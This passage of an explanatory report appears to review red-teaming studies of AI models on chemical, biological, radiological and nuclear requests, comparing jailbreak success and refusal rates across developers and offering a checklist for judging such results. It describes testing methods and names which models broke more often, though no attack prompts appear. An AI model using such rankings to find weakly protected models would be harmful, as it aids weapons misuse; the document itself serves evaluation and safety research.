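4. Look at how hard the testers tried. Note the number of tries per request, whether they adapted to refusals, and whether the rate counts attempts, requests or conversations.
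5. Look for results on harmless requests and for the judge's error rates on each model.
6. Compare models only within the study, and give little weight to gaps that a few more failures could close.
7. Look for a newer test of the same model or developer, and work out whether the model, the alias or a hosted safeguard changed in between.

These steps help readers decide what they can still conclude about a model from its refusal rate, but not how much danger remains. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) discusses his preprint on how far biosecurity test results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

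#### The 2025 study of ten models

The first step gives different results for the models at the two ends of the range that Kumar and colleagues reported. Someone could retest the Claude Opus 4 snapshot if Anthropic still offers it, and SecureBio tested Claude Opus 4 with different prompts in 2026. Nobody can repeat the Mistral test from the model's alias alone.

Even repeating the test with the Claude snapshot might not reproduce the original conditions, because Anthropic has changed its classifiers since then. If the newer classifiers run on the old model, a rerun today would test the 2025 model with 2026 classifiers. A lower attack success rate would then mean that Anthropic's service had improved, not that the original result was wrong.

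The study's main comparison, between Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Small, still holds for the spring of 2025. Its finding that the wording of a request can change the result by tens of points also holds, and now has much broader support. Conley and Chang found even larger changes in newer models, although they covered other harms and changed the requests themselves as well as their form.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all released newer models, so neither the range in the paper nor the narrower one on Enkrypt AI's own page describes the industry today.

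The chemical, radiological and nuclear tests most need to be rerun, because the later tests of Mistral's models in BioTIER and RefusalBench cover only biology. A useful rerun would test dated versions from all the developers through their public APIs, include conversations as well as single messages, and pair every harmful request with a harmless one. The researchers withheld their own 200 prompts, so outsiders would have to start with the published half of FORTRESS or write new prompts.

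*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a newer set of dual-use chemistry scenarios that Scale AI developed with advice from US government specialists. The scenarios test whether a model gives the same help to legitimate research and to harmful activity. They may help address the missing balance between refusals and usefulness for chemistry requests, but not for radiological or nuclear ones.

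### Whether the gap has persisted

Strictly speaking, a gap persists if the same two models still differ by a similar amount on the same test. BioTIER's repeat runs come closest to checking this, though they cover only five to seven weeks. In SecureBio's published refusal rates, Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrank from 49.4 to 21.5 points, while its lead over GPT-5.5 grew from 27.7 to 42.7. So differences between leading developers can change by more than ten points within two months, in either direction.

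The larger gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's models has reappeared rather than persisted in this strict sense. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues measured an 81-point difference in overall attack success rate between one Anthropic model and one Mistral model. A year later, models from the two companies were again far apart in both RefusalBench and BioTIER. These studies used different prompts and judges, and mostly different models, so an accident of one test is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

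But the recurring wide gap is between Anthropic's best-protected models and Mistral's, not between all of the two companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the extra CBRN classifiers, refused 28.1% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, only 18 or 19 percentage points more than Mistral's models. The 2026 evidence for the wide gap comes from biology. FAR.AI's results also show large differences on chemical, radiological and nuclear requests in July 2026, but between other companies, so they can't show whether Mistral has improved in those fields since 2025.

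Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides a later check, with results up to December 2026. Gray Swan has tested 54 models, using both single messages and conversations, to measure how often jailbreaks get them to give harmful help with chemical or biological weapons. It keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and collects new attacks through public competitions.

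The table shows its rates for three models released in November. The columns for ten attempts are calculated from the one-attempt rate *b* as 1 − (1 − b)¹⁰, which assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, ten attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 2.9% | 25% |
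| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 6.2% | 47% |

Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse some requests under every attack, which would make the ten-attempt figures too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than those figures indicate. The calculation mainly shows why a success rate of a few per cent on one attempt does not mean near-perfect protection.

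Gemini 4 Neon failed about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical attacks and about twice as often on biological ones. Google's model was also much easier to break than OpenAI's in FAR.AI's July test. The order is the same in newer models from both companies, but the two results can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because they measure different things. For example, if a tester tries 100 attacks on each of 100 requests, the break rate is 6% whether six attacks work on every request and the rest on none, or each attack works on six requests. But there are six universal jailbreaks in the first case and none in the second.

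Biological attacks succeeded more often than chemical ones against all three models, although FAR.AI had found biology better protected. Google and OpenAI may have strengthened their chemical safeguards since July. Gray Swan may also have chosen harder biological attacks, or defined a successful attack differently. OpenAI's two models differ by 0.4 points in biology, which is too little to rank them without a margin of error.

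These three results cover only Google and OpenAI, so they don't update the comparison between Anthropic and Mistral. The spread was wider in a competition that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra broke in 0.3% of attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. Those rates are not specific to CBRN, and they depend heavily on who was attacking, since only 1,179 participants broke any model.
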